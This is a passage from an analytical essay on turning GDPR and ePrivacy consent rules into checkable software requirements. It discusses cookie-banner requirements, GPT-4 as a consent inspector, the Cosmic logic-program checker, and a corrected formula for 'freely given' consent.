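# Consent as a software requirement: what can be checked, and what it offers for specifying data use by AI systems

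## Valid consent in law and requirements in software

In data protection law, consent is a person's agreement to the use of information about them. The best-known rules on consent are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. Personal data are any information about an identifiable person, such as a name, an email address or a record of where someone went. That person is the data subject, and the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller. "Processing" covers nearly anything the controller might do with the data, including storing them.

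Most people now give consent through software. They tick a box or click a banner, and a program records their choice and acts on it. Whoever writes that program has to decide what "freely given" means in code. Lawyers and software engineers use different vocabularies for this job.

### The law of consent

Under Article 4(11) of the GDPR, consent is a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The regulation's explanatory notes, called recitals, clarify these four elements. Consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment (Recital 42). It is also not a valid ground where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, as there often is between a citizen and a public authority (Recital 43). Consent is specific when it attaches to a declared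 purpose, so agreeing to delivery updates does not mean agreeing to advertising. It is informed only if the person knows at least who the controller is and what the data are for. It is unambiguous only if the person acts to give it, so silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count (Recital 32).

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national data protection authorities sit, reduced the four elements of valid consent to a checklist in a short summary, *Consent under GDPR* (2026). Consent is invalid if any item is missing, so in a program the items would be joined by a logical AND.

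Article 7 also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that the person consented, and to let them withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal does not make earlier lawful processing unlawful. Consent must also come before the processing starts. No article states this explicitly, but the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) bases it on Article 6, which makes processing lawful where the person "has given" consent, and on the need for a legal ground from the moment processing begins.

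Consent is one of six such grounds, or legal bases. Article 6 also allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person, to comply with a legal obligation, to protect someone's vital interests, to carry out a public task, or to pursue a legitimate interest of the controller or a third party, unless the person's interests or rights override it. For example, an online shop does not need consent to print a customer's address on a parcel. The EDPB considers consent the wrong basis in this case, because the contract already covers the processing.

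A controller must choose its legal basis before it collects any data, and must tell people which one it chose. If its consents turn out to be defective, it may not claim afterwards that it had a legitimate interest all along. Software therefore needs to attach a purpose and a legal basis to each item of data, because withdrawing consent ends the uses that rest on consent but not those that rest on a contract.

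A separate rule, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, governs cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. Anyone who stores information on a user's device, or reads information already there, must first give the user clear and comprehensive information and get their consent. The exceptions are storage or access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication, and storage or access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user explicitly requested. The second exception covers a cookie that remembers the contents of a shopping basket, but not an advertising cookie. Legitimate interest is not an exception, so it cannot replace consent. The directive uses the GDPR's standard of consent, so the four elements apply to cookie banners too.

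One practice can need consent under both the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. In real-time bidding, software auctions the advertising space on a page each time someone opens it, and the bidders look at personal data about the visitor. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*, argue that no legal basis in the GDPR other than consent fits real-time bidding, and that the ePrivacy Directive also requires consent.

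These texts differ in legal weight. The articles of the GDPR are binding, as are the rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union on what the articles mean. Recitals help with interpretation but create no duties of their own. Guidelines 05/2020 rank lower still, because they only interpret the law and a court may read it differently. The EDPB issues guidelines so that the national authorities apply the law consistently, and a controller that ignores them takes a risk.

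Take-it-or-leave-it consent shows why the ranking matters. Article 7(4) requires that "utmost account" be taken of whether a service depends on consent to processing it does not need. Under Recital 43, such consent is presumed not to be free. The EDPB sees "very limited space" for exceptions and none for cookie walls, which hide a page until the visitor accepts cookies. Each source is stricter than the last but has less legal authority. Coding "no cookie walls" is prudent, but it implements the EDPB's reading of the law rather than the statute itself.

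The ban on pre-ticked boxes has a firmer legal basis, because a court judgment supports it as well as Recital 32. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the Court of Justice held in the 2019 Planet49 case that a box users must untick to refuse cookies does not yield valid consent.

### Requirement, specification and domain knowledge

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve. In the 1990s, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished requirements from specifications in a way that suits legal rules well. A requirement is a statement of what should be true in the world once the system is in use, while a specification describes how the system itself behaves. Because most of what people care about happens outside the system, a specification alone is rarely enough to show that a requirement is met. Showing this also takes domain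 knowledge, meaning relevant facts about the world outside the system.

Santos, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning*, apply Zave and Jackson's formula for this to consent:

S, K ⊢ R

S is the specification, K the domain knowledge and R the requirement. The turnstile sign in the middle means that R follows from S and K together. A satisfaction argument fills in the formula for an actual system. At a level crossing, for example, R is that no car is on the track when a train passes. S is that the barrier comes down when a sensor fires. K is that the sensor fires whenever a train approaches and that drivers do not steer around a lowered barrier. If drivers steer around it, R fails even if the software is flawless.

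Legislators mostly write about the world, so their rules tend to be on the R side. In *Legal Requirements Acquisition for the Specification of Legally Compliant Information Systems*, Breaux (2009) observed that the US federal standards on accessible technology largely describe products, while the US privacy rule for medical records largely describes what people and organisations do. A hospital can notify a patient by telephone, by email or face to face, with or without a computer. The GDPR's articles on consent resemble the medical rule and would make sense in an office that used only paper forms.

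For consent, K has to contain ordinary facts, such as that the customer can read the language of the form. It also has to contain legal interpretations, such as that a tick counts as an affirmative action and that a vague purpose is not specific. Santos and colleagues took their K from Guidelines 05/2020, which they condensed into a rubric, and they note that anyone who works this way must update the rubric when new guidelines or judgments arrive. The guidelines do not bind courts, so conclusions that rest on them do not either, and a judge may reject a premise even if the derivation is valid.

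### A newsletter sign-up box

Suppose an online shop wants to email its customers a weekly newsletter of offers. The EDPB expects most online marketing messages to need consent under the ePrivacy rules, although Recital 47 leaves open the use of legitimate interest for direct marketing. So the shop adds a consent box to its order page. The requirement, R, is that everyone who receives the newsletter has validly consented to it and has not withdrawn that consent. A satisfaction argument for R would need roughly the following.

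| Condition | S: how the program behaves | K: what else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | The order goes through with or without a tick | The customer does not depend on the shop and loses nothing by refusing |
| Specific | The program uses the list for the newsletter only | No employee copies the list for some other use |
| Informed | The text beside the box gives the shop's name, the purpose, the data used and the right to withdraw | The text is true, and the customer can understand it |
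| Unambiguous | The box starts empty, and only a tick adds an address | The customer meant to tick it, and typed their own address |
| Before use | No address enters the list before the tick | The shop has not also loaded a list that it bought |
| Provable | The program stores the time, the session and the wording on screen | Nobody has altered the records |
| Withdrawable | A link in every issue removes the address with one click | The customer can find the link, and any mailing firm the shop hires stops too |

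A programmer with access to the code can verify the whole of the middle column. The right-hand column is another matter.

Some of what the table assumes can instead be specified as program behaviour. As the table stands, someone could sign up a stranger as a prank. If the program is specified to send a confirmation link to the address and add it to the list only after a click, K needs only the smaller, safer assumption that whoever opens the mailbox is its owner. The EDPB describes a similar two-stage procedure for explicit consent, a stricter form that the GDPR requires for health data, among other things.

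Other parts of K cannot be moved into S. One of the EDPB's examples is a municipality that offers residents an email list with news about road works. The Board considers consent freely given there because nobody has to join, those who stay off the list miss no core service, and the same information is on the municipality's website. If the municipality removed the information from its website, the sign-up program would stay the same, but a resident who must know whether her street will be closed would have much less of a choice. Nobody could distinguish the two situations by inspecting S.

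Whether consent law can be turned into software requirements depends on how much of consent lies in S, where software can check it. People who specify the behaviour of AI systems face the same division. They can log and test which personal data a system collects, keeps and passes on, but much of what makes a use acceptable depends on the people concerned. Consent is a useful precedent for them because lawyers and engineers have already spent years trying to determine which parts of it software can check.

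### Ways of checking

A condition for consent is checkable if a stated procedure can decide whether it is met. The procedure can be a software test, human inspection, or a user study. Software can load a page and, without clicking anything, list the cookies it sets. Human inspection is for matters of judgment, such as whether "improving user experience" names a purpose (the EDPB considers it too vague). A user study can show what people noticed or understood. In an EDPB example, a company that has received complaints shows its consent text to panels of customers, gives them a questionnaire on what they understood, and keeps testing until the panels find the text understandable. One group of lawyers and computer scientists has sorted 22 requirements for cookie banners by these three methods.

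Software can easily check thousands of websites, and it gives the same answer each time it checks an unchanged page. Human inspectors are less consistent. Santos and colleagues had three investigators judge 18 of the EDPB's own examples against their consent requirements, after removing any wording that gave away the Board's verdict. Agreement was 47% on Cohen's kappa, where zero is the level expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. It rose to 100% after the three met to discuss their differences. This suggests that the cases had answers careful readers could accept, though the investigators may have persuaded one another in the meeting. User studies provide evidence of what people think, but only for the participants and wording tested.

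The controller's duty to prove consent makes consent easier to check with software. Breaux distinguishes compliant systems, which do nothing that the rules forbid, from accountable ones, where someone can trace each action back to the rule that governs it. A system can be compliant and leave no evidence of it. That is not enough for consent, because Article 7 puts the burden of proof on the controller. The EDPB suggests keeping data on the session, documentation of the consent procedure at that time, and a copy of the information on the screen. It does not accept a mere reference to a correctly configured website. A program can establish in seconds whether such records exist. The records prove that a click happened and what was displayed next to it, but not that anybody read it.

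None of these procedures has legal authority. In *A Rapid Review Regarding the Concept of Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering*, Ruohonen (2025) found no proper definition of a "legal requirement" in the 21 papers reviewed, and pointed out that validation is ultimately up to regulators and possibly courts. Some legal terms also have open texture, which means that how they apply to an unforeseen case is unsettled until someone judges it. Breaux accordingly uses a modest notion of compliance, as "efforts to maintain a defensible position in a court of law".

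Software can often provide a one-sided check, which tests for a necessary condition of valid consent. Failing the check proves a violation, but passing it does not prove compliance. For example, consent given by ticking a box is valid only if the box started empty, so a box that started ticked rules out valid consent. A box that started empty passes the check even if the statement of purpose beside it is false, which makes the consent invalid.

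Even establishing a failure takes some domain knowledge, because the tester has to know that the controller relies on consent. Suppose the shop puts a pre-ticked box next to "use my address for delivery". The contract already allows that use, so it stays lawful. The shop is at fault for asking, because the EDPB regards it as fundamentally unfair to tell people that the use depends on their consent when the controller relies on another basis.

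## Translating consent law into requirements that can be checked

*Are cookie banners indeed compliant with the law?* (Santos, Bielova and Matte, 2019) derives the 22 requirements for cookie banners from consent law in four steps. It ranks the legal sources, splits each legal notion into narrower requirements, states what violates each requirement, and identifies a means of detecting the violation. The paper describes the web as of June 2020, so some of its technical conclusions are out of date, but the method is still usable.

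### From a legal phrase to a violation

The ranking orders sources by legal weight, from binding law down to guidelines. A bottom tier holds the team's own interpretations, which they label as either legal reasoning or computer science. The ranking matters most when sources conflict. In 2019 the Spanish data protection authority's guide still accepted scrolling down a page as consent, while the Court held in Planet49 that only active behaviour counts as consent. A requirement based on the judgment stands because the judgment ranks above the guide.

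The 22 requirements come from dividing up seven broader conditions. Four are the elements of consent in Article 4(11), and three come from elsewhere in the regulation: consent must come before the data is processed, the request must be readable and accessible, and the person must be able to revoke consent. The divisions often follow how the web works more closely than how the law is worded.

One example is "prior" consent. The ePrivacy Directive's cookie rule covers both storing information on a device and gaining access to it. Storing is easy to translate into a requirement that a site get consent before it stores an identifier, a string that lets a tracker recognise the visitor later. Access is harder because the browser automatically sends cookies whenever a page loads something from the company that set them, so advertisers do not read them from the browser themselves. The team therefore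 added a separate requirement that consent come before the browser sends an identifier. This requirement appears in no legal source and in none of the eight national authorities' guidelines that the team compared.

Leaving it out would have left a large gap. In one of their tests, a browser received an advertising cookie from google.com and then opened w3schools.com, a site for web developers, which showed no consent banner. The page loaded a Google search tool, and the browser sent the cookie to Google with the request.

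Each requirement then gets a violation condition, which is more useful to a tester than the requirement itself because a single observation can show whether it is met. Writing the condition down also means making distinctions that the legal phrase leaves unclear. A banner that blocks the page and offers no way to refuse is a "tracking wall" (the cookie wall of the EDPB's guidelines). A banner that blocks the page but lets the visitor accept or refuse is a "consent wall", which the team consider needlessly disruptive.

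Some notions are hard to turn into conditions that can be checked. For the requirement of a balanced choice between accepting and refusing, the violation condition is "A banner does not provide a fair choice", which only negates the requirement. The team add a long list of tricks, such as a green "accept all" next to a white "reject all", or an "OK" button larger than the one marked "Configure". The list helps an inspector but does not define fairness, and a designer can always invent a trick that is not on it.

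The last step is to specify which method (software, inspection or user study) can detect the violation. On eBay's site in July 2019, for example, the team looked in the browser's storage and found an advertising cookie already in place while the banner still said that using the site meant accepting cookies.

### The verdicts

The table lists all 22 requirements in short form. "Guidance" means the strongest support comes from non-binding sources, sometimes together with the team's own reading of the law. "Inspection" means inspection by a person, which is sufficient by itself unless otherwise noted.

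| Heading | Requirement | Violation | Strongest source | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Consent before storing an identifier | The site stores one first | Binding | Inspection or software, each only in part |
| Prior | Consent before sending an identifier | The browser sends one first | Own technical analysis | Software, in part |
| Free | No merging with a contract | One request covers both | Binding | Inspection; software in part |
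| Free | No tracking wall | Only visitors who accept get in | Guidance | Inspection |
| Specific | Separate consent per purpose | One request bundles several purposes | Binding | Inspection |
| Informed | Accessible information page | There is no such page | Guidance | Inspection, or software in part, with a user study |
| Informed | Details of the trackers | Purpose, recipients, storage period or name is missing | Binding | Inspection; software in part |
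| Informed | How to set preferences | No explanation of the options | Guidance | Inspection; software in part |
| Informed | Who the controller is | No mention of the controller | Binding | Inspection; software in part |
| Informed | The person's rights | No mention of the rights | Binding | Inspection; software in part |
| Unambiguous | Affirmative action | Closing the banner counts as consent, or a box starts ticked | Binding | Inspection and software together, in part |
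| Unambiguous | Configurable banner | "Accept and close" is the only option | Guidance | Inspection or software, in part |
| Unambiguous | Balanced choice | The design favours accepting | Guidance | Inspection |
| Unambiguous | Record consent only after a choice | The site records consent before any action | Guidance | Software, in part |
| Unambiguous | Record the right choice | The record differs from the click | Guidance | Inspection and software together, in part |
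| Readable | Distinguishable request | Other matters are mixed in | Binding | Inspection; software in part |
| Readable | Intelligible request | Average users do not understand it | Binding | User study |
| Readable | Easily accessible request | The settings are far from the banner | Binding | User study |
| Readable | Clear and plain language | The wording is legalistic, vague or slanted | Binding | User study |
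| Readable | No consent wall | The page stays blocked until the visitor chooses | Guidance | Inspection; software in part |
| Revocable | Choice can change later | Withdrawing is impossible or harder than consenting | Binding | Inspection |
| Revocable | Delete the consent record and tell third parties | The site does not do both | Own technical analysis | Not possible |

Software alone can fully check none of the requirements. A human inspector can fully check 12, though one of these, the accessible information page, also needs a user study because some visitors will find a link that others miss. Three others need only user studies. Six are only partly checkable by any means, and one is not checkable at all. The team mark the configurable banner as partly checkable, although they also say a human operator can judge whether a banner offers options. Counting it as fully checkable would raise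 the inspector's total to 13 and leave five partly checkable.

Twelve of the requirements are based on binding law. A person can check seven of them by inspection, three need user studies, and the other two (no storing before consent, and affirmative action) can be only partly checked.

A "fully checkable" requirement can still take a lot of work to check. To find out whether a site names every recipient of its data, someone has to read its policies. Santos, Bielova and Matte cite Timothy Libert's finding that a site's own policy and those of its third parties take more than 84 minutes to read on average. They advise against doing this by hand. The result can also depend on the device. The banner of the British radio station LBC passed the consent-wall test on a desktop computer but failed it on a phone, where it covered most of the screen.

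### Why software falls short

Much of the difficulty is in establishing what a site is doing, rather than in interpreting the law. To catch a site that stores identifiers too early, software must determine whether a random-looking string in a browser is an identifier. Researchers guess from its length, expiry date and randomness. The software must also determine what the identifier is for, since some purposes need no consent, and the site's own explanation may not help. For example, the policy of the advertising company PubMatic described one cookie as "used to determine if repixeling is in progress".

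Missing technical standards cause much of the rest. Some sites store the visitor's choice in the format of the Transparency and Consent Framework, a specification from the advertising industry body IAB Europe. On those sites, an inspector can refuse everything, open a browser extension that the team built, and see whether the site recorded a refusal. On a site with its own format, nobody outside the company knows where to look. The one "not possible" in the table has the same cause. Websites have no common way to tell third parties that a visitor has withdrawn consent, so an observer can't check whether they have done so. A common format would make several of these requirements checkable without changing the law.

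No format would do the same for the three requirements that need user studies, because whether a request is intelligible depends on the reader.

The verdicts also cover only what an outsider can check with a browser. The team could not examine the consent records a site keeps on its own servers, but the site's engineers could, and so could a regulator with access. The newsletter program in the previous section looked far easier to check than these banners partly because its tester had the code.

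The tally leaves out some of the hardest questions. The team excluded imbalances of power between the person and the controller, because these need case-by-case judgment. They also excluded children's consent, explicit consent, and whether the purpose given in a banner is specific. A banner that says "to improve your experience" therefore counts as stating a purpose under the 22 requirements. The share that software or a lone inspector could settle would be smaller if the excluded questions were counted.

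Engineers can also start from the law and write down what a system must do. Schumm and Stiller (2026), in *Functional Requirements for Decentralized and Self-Sovereign Identities*, did this for identity systems in which people hold their own digital credentials. Earlier reviewers had judged such systems directly against broad qualities like portability, and nobody could retrace how they reached their verdicts. Schumm and Stiller list 24 of these qualities, including consent. For each, they look for a legal obligation in the GDPR or in eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification, and then identify a process that would fulfil it. They write the resulting requirement in a fixed pattern, such as "the system shall provide [person] with the ability to [action]".

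When they compared their list with published design patterns for identity systems, they found no pattern for consent. Their requirements are definite enough for a programmer to build and test, but they are weaker as evidence of valid consent, because a system can let people refuse and still deny them the service if they do.

### GPT-4 as the inspector

Inspection by a person covers more of the requirements in the table than any other method, but it is slow. Santos, Breaux and colleagues tried using language models instead. (Sarah Santos led this study, and Cristiana Santos led the one on cookie banners.) They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models now several generations old, descriptions of mobile apps and asked whether each app met a given consent requirement.

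The team used eight requirements from the EDPB's guidelines. Four concern whether consent is free: power imbalance, conditionality (whether consent comes bundled with contract terms), granularity (whether people can choose purpose by purpose) and detriment. The team joined these four in a logical formula. The other four are that consent is specific, informed and unambiguous, and that people can withdraw it as easily as they gave it.

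The team created its own cases because an experiment like this needs hundreds with known answers, and legal sources contain very few. The guidelines contain 24 examples, of which 18 were usable. Among 235 enforcement decisions from the second half of 2023, the team found 50 that involved consent, and judged that only about a quarter of those were likely to depend on software design.

The team collected the descriptions of the 50 most popular apps in Apple's and Google's stores in each of the 27 EU countries, and drew 200 from each store. GPT-3.5 extracted what the apps do with personal data and wrote short scenarios. The team then had GPT-3.5 add to each scenario a list of design practices meant to either satisfy or break one of the eight requirements. This produced 384 descriptions, 24 of each kind for every requirement.

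Two investigators who had not helped design this process read the descriptions and decided whether each met its requirement. Their verdicts became the answer key. On a first batch of 16, their agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 50%, close to the 47% that other members of the team had reached on the EDPB's own examples. After discussing the procedure, they reached 76% on the rest, and this rose to 91% after they talked through some remaining disagreements.

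Most of the trouble came from conditionality and power imbalance. In one description, the app required users to accept its terms and conditions, but the text included a declaration that conditionality was "false". One investigator followed the declaration, and the other judged from the facts. They agreed to ignore such declarations from then on.

For the test itself, the prompt contained the team's definition of the requirement, the description of the app, and the requirement, with an instruction to answer True or False. The team kept some cases back as worked examples and tested on 300. They put each question ten times in a positive wording and ten times in a negated one, which makes 6,000 answers for each combination of model and prompt. With the prompt that suited GPT-4 best, the two models gave the right answer this often:

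| Requirement | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power imbalance | 87.6% | 95.0% |
| Conditionality | 76.1% | 79.7% |
| Granularity | 67.6% | 98.9% |
| Detriment | 84.9% | 100% |
| Specific | 73.0% | 97.1% |
| Informed | 67.2% | 100% |
| Unambiguous | 67.5% | 96.2% |
| Withdrawal | 84.6% | 97.8% |
| Overall | 76.1% | 95.6% |

The stronger model scored much higher on most of the other requirements but gained less than four points on conditionality. Showing GPT-3.5 a worked example that included the reasoning raised its overall score to 93.1% but lowered its conditionality score to 72.2%.

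The experiment cannot distinguish between two plausible explanations. One is that the model has to judge what data a contract needs, since bundling only matters if the contract does not need the data, and this judgment is difficult for people too. The other is that the test material was poor. The generated practices for conditionality focused on accepting terms and conditions and neglected unnecessary data, and nine of them illustrated the opposite of what the team had requested.

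The overall figure also overstates how well the method would test for valid consent. GPT-4 checked each description against one requirement, but real consent has to meet all eight. If its errors were independent of one another, GPT-4 would get all eight verdicts right for about 68% of apps. It was also more likely to pass a description that failed its requirement than to fail one that met it, which is awkward for a compliance tool. It was right about 93.2% of the failing descriptions and 96.7% of the passing ones. GPT-3.5, with the same prompt, was right about only 48.6% of the failing ones.

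Newer models would presumably do better, but a better score on this test would not mean much, because many of the descriptions include statements about whether the requirement was met. The team found such statements in 256 of the 384 descriptions and considered 66 of them overtly leading. One description of a security app ends with "the 'granularity' requirement is not fulfilled". The team had agreed to ignore these statements, but the prompt did not tell the model to do so.

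The descriptions also supply facts that a real inspector would have to find out. One of them, for a short-video app, specifies that the app processes data only for its stated purposes. In the formula S, K ⊢ R, the model takes S and K as given and checks only whether R follows. This helps a designer who is still deciding what to build and knows the plan is accurate, but it cannot reveal that an app already on sale behaves differently from its description.

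### Consent rules as a logic program

*Breaking the Illusion* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents Cosmic, a system that checks web forms on live websites. These forms, such as newsletter sign-ups and requests for a product demonstration, ask people directly for their names, email addresses and phone numbers. Cosmic uses language models to read the forms and a logic program to assess them.

Cosmic first identifies the purposes for which the company relies on consent from the site's privacy policy, because any tester has to know these before reporting a violation. An AI agent then browses the site until it finds a form with one of those purposes, or stops after 30 steps. A language model extracts the parts of the form from both the page's code and a screenshot, since the relevant sentence is often outside the form itself. Cosmic translates all this information into a list of facts in a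 small formal language and applies the rules to them.

The rules are in Datalog, a programming language that consists of facts and of rules for deriving further facts. There are nine, which the team wrote in consultation with a legal expert, largely from guidance by the UK's data protection regulator. The rule against pre-ticked boxes reads:

P8(E) ⇐ P2(\_, \_, E), ¬Selected(E)

E is an element on the page. The arrow means "holds if", the comma means "and", the sign ¬ means "not", and an underscore stands for anything. P2, another of the nine rules, holds when E is something a visitor can select, such as a checkbox, and the accompanying text states a purpose. So E passes P8 if it asks for consent to some purpose and is not selected by default. To find violations, Cosmic looks for the same pattern without the ¬.

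Suppose the online shop from the previous section ticks its newsletter box in advance. Cosmic would record that the page has an item of type "checkbox", that the text beside it has the purpose of sending weekly offers, and that the box is selected. The first two facts satisfy P2. All three together match the violation pattern, so Cosmic reports a pre-selected consent and the element at fault. If the shop clears the box, the third fact no longer holds and the pattern doesn't match.

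An empty box can still be a trap. On the website of the magazine Good Housekeeping, Li and colleagues found a sign-up form whose box started empty, next to a request to tick it "if you'd rather not receive these emails". A visitor who skips the box gets the emails. P8 finds nothing wrong, because nothing is selected. A separate rule, P9, requires an affirmative request:

P9(E) ⇐ (P1(R, \_, E); P2(R, \_, E)), Polarity(R), Item(E, \_, \_)

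R is the text of the request, the semicolon means "or", and P1 covers requests that name an action, such as ticking a box or pressing "subscribe". Polarity(R) holds only if the request is phrased affirmatively. The language model classes the request as negative because of the "not" in the sentence, so Polarity fails and Cosmic reports an opt-out.

The rules are literal. If the magazine ticked that same box in advance, Cosmic would report two violations, even though a visitor who left it ticked would get no emails.

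Li and colleagues ran Cosmic on 5,823 English-language websites through a UK connection and found 3,598 forms that relied on consent. They report "3,384 violations" on 94.1% of the forms. The 3,384 must be the number of forms with at least one violation, because it is 94.1% of 3,598, and the separate violations they list add up to 4,453 even without the "genuine choice" category. Elsewhere they report 3,485 violations in 3,599 forms, or 96.8%, without explaining the difference.

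The next table compares the results with a manual check, in which two team members examined 150 forms. Its last column shows how many of Cosmic's reports in that sample were correct.

| Violation | Forms in the full run | Correct reports in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| No information on withdrawal | 3,223 (89.6%) | 98 of 99 |
| No controller named | 440 (12.2%) | 3 of 6 |
| Several purposes under one choice | 435 (12.1%) | 7 of 9 |
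| No purpose stated | 286 (7.9%) | 1 of 1 |
| Consent selected in advance | 49 (1.4%) | 12 of 12 |
| Opt-out wording | 20 (0.6%) | 1 of 2 |
| No genuine choice | Not given | 1 of 1 |

In a manual check, Li and colleagues found that Cosmic detected 98.6% of violations and correctly cleared 99.1% of forms that had none. Both figures are high, but there is little evidence for the rarer violations, since three of the seven types had only one true case in the sample. Half of the reports of a missing controller were wrong, mostly because the company showed its name as a logo and Cosmic reads only text. If that proportion held in the full run, about 220 of the 440 reports of a missing controller would be false, though six cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

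The errors occur when the language model interprets the text. In one case, it misread a newsletter's description of its topics as several different purposes, so Cosmic reported bundled consent. Given the same facts, the logic always gives the same answer, in a fifth of a second on average.

Nearly all of the headline figure comes from forms that do not tell people they can withdraw consent. This result depends on where the translated rule requires that information to appear. Cosmic checks for it on the form, while the cookie-banner requirements place it on an information page linked from the banner. A sign-up form with a link to a policy that explains withdrawal would fail under Cosmic's rule and pass under the cookie-banner rule, although both teams derive their rule from the same regulation.

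The rate is also uncertain. In the sample, 99 of the 150 forms (66%) lacked the information, compared with 89.6% in the full run. A gap that large would not arise by chance in a random sample of 150, so either the sample was unrepresentative or Cosmic was less accurate in the full run than in the test.

### Accuracy against what?

In both studies, "accurate" means that the system's output matched the judgments of two members of the research team. The pair who checked GPT-4 applied a summary of the EDPB's guidelines to invented apps, while the pair who checked Cosmic looked for the seven violations on real forms. The Cosmic pair agreed with each other (kappa of 86%) far more than the GPT-4 pair did, and a legal expert confirmed a third of their labels.

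The difference probably comes from the questions. People can check whether a form mentions withdrawal by reading it, but to decide whether a user has been "compelled to consent", a phrase from the GPT-4 study's definition of conditionality, they have to judge the user's situation. People agree more when a question depends more on what the page visibly shows, but the answer then covers less of what the law requires.

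High agreement also does not show that the rules are correct. If the law lets a company explain withdrawal behind a link, then Cosmic's rule is too strict, but the score would still be 98 out of 99 because the people who checked its output used the same rule.

A test against the law itself would use cases that an authority or a court has already decided. Santos, Breaux and colleagues had something close to this in 18 EDPB examples that came with the Board's verdicts, but they scored GPT-4 on the invented apps. Li and colleagues wrote to 30 website operators about violations they had found. One acknowledged the message, and most of the others had not answered by the time of publication, so it is unknown how many would have disputed the findings.

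How much this matters depends on who is using the checker. Li and colleagues suggest that developers skip the browsing and give their own forms directly to the rule engine. Such a developer wants to know whether the form follows a published set of rules, so agreement with those rules is the right measure. A regulator who wants to fine a company can use the same output only as a lead, because someone still has to confirm that the company relies on consent, that the language model read the form correctly, and that the law requires what the rule requires.

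## "Freely given"

In its 2020 guidelines, the EDPB divides "freely given" into four parts: imbalance of power, conditionality, granularity and detriment. The 22 cookie-banner requirements left out imbalance of power, and GPT-4 scored lowest on conditionality.

An imbalance of power exists when one side has so much power over the other that refusing is unrealistic, as is often the case with employers and public authorities. Conditionality means that people must agree to a use of their data that is not needed for the contract or service they want. Granularity means that people can choose separately for each purpose. Detriment is any harm that follows from refusing or withdrawing consent.

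### What a checker would have to observe

One of the EDPB's examples is a photo-editing app that works only if users turn on location tracking and accept behavioural advertising. A tester can quickly check whether the app demands location access by refusing the permission and seeing whether the editor still opens. The tester must also judge whether editing photos requires a location. The answer is obvious here, but only because the tester knows what the app is for. The EDPB asks for a "direct and objective link" between the data and the performance of the contract, and no program can determine that from what the app displays.

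Detriment may also appear only after a user withdraws consent, so a test of the original request alone can miss it. In another example, a lifestyle app asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, which it does not need. The user agrees, but when she later withdraws her consent, the app works only to a limited extent. The EDPB concludes that her consent was never valid, so the company must delete the movement data it collected.

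| Part | What to observe | In the software | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | Whether the person depends on the controller | Almost nothing | Employment, public authority, market position |
| Conditionality | Whether the service works after a refusal, and whether it needs the data | How the service behaves after a refusal | What the contract is for |
| Granularity | Whether each purpose has its own yes and no | The controls and what they switch | Whether the purposes really differ |
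| Detriment | What a person loses by refusing or withdrawing | Lost features, higher prices | Treatment by other people, lost contacts, fear |

The wording of a request can also put pressure on users, and human readers can check that wording. Santos, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?*, coded the text of 407 banners collected in March 2020. They found positive framing, such as a promise of "the best possible web experience", in 30% of banners, and negative framing, such as a warning that "some nice features" might stop working, in 2%. They count both as breaches of the "freely given" requirement, though the warning fits that label better because it threatens a loss. The coders agreed fairly well on what the banners said (kappa between 71% and 80%), but the study didn't involve users, so it can't show that anyone felt pressured.

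### Repairing the formula

Santos, Breaux and colleagues combined the four parts into one formula for freely given consent, F:

F = ¬P ∧ ¬C ∧ G ∧ ¬D

The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". P means that there is a power imbalance, C means that the purpose is bundled with other contract terms, and G means that the person can choose which purposes to accept. D is the statement "The data subject can refuse or withdraw consent and incur no detriment."

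The formula rightly negates P and C, which describe something wrong, but D describes something that should hold, so negating it reverses the meaning. F is then true only if the person loses something by refusing or withdrawing. The online shop with the newsletter box would fail because its customers lose nothing by leaving the box empty, but it would pass if it started deleting the loyalty points of everyone who refused.

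This is probably a slip. The team's rubric has an entry called "Detriment", and if D had simply meant "there is detriment", ¬D would have been correct. The accuracy figures for GPT-4 do not depend on it, because nobody fed the model's verdicts into the formula. A developer who did so would get wrong answers. The fix is to write N for "no detriment on refusal or withdrawal":

F = ¬P ∧ ¬C ∧ G ∧ N

The other fault is in ¬P, which makes every consent given under an imbalance invalid. This matches a literal reading of Recital 43. The EDPB reads it less strictly, and the team's own rubric follows the EDPB in accepting that consent can be free despite an imbalance if the controller demonstrates that refusing brings no detriment. In one of the EDPB's examples, a landowner needs permits from both her municipality and the provincial government. They ask to merge her files to spare her duplicate paperwork,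 and will process the applications separately if she refuses. The EDPB considers her consent freely given, but the formula makes it invalid because both controllers are public authorities and P is therefore true.

To follow the rubric, ¬P has to become "no imbalance, or no detriment". With ∨ for "or":

F = (¬P ∨ N) ∧ ¬C ∧ G ∧ N

But the formula already requires N at the end. Whenever N is true, the bracket is true too, so the bracket never changes the result and can go:

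F = ¬C ∧ G ∧ N

P has dropped out, which looks odd given how much the guidelines have to say about imbalance. Its effect is on proof. The controller has to prove valid consent in every case, so an imbalance does not move the legal burden from one side to the other. It changes what everyone assumes at the start. A shop that shows its orders go through without a tick has usually done enough, and a customer who disagrees would have to point to some harm. With an employer, the EDPB starts from the assumption that staff fear the consequences of refusing. The employer then has to bring evidence that there are none, and an employee who complains does not have to find a colleague who suffered for saying no. As a rule for a program:

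If P, treat N as false until the controller shows that it is true.

A compliance tool using the original formula would reject every consent form from an employer, whereas one using the repaired formula would require the employer to provide evidence.

P does not vanish from the truth condition entirely, because the EDPB uses two standards of detriment. In general it looks for "significant negative consequences", but employees can consent only if there are "no adverse consequences at all". If N₁ is the ordinary standard and N₂ the strict one, the formula becomes:

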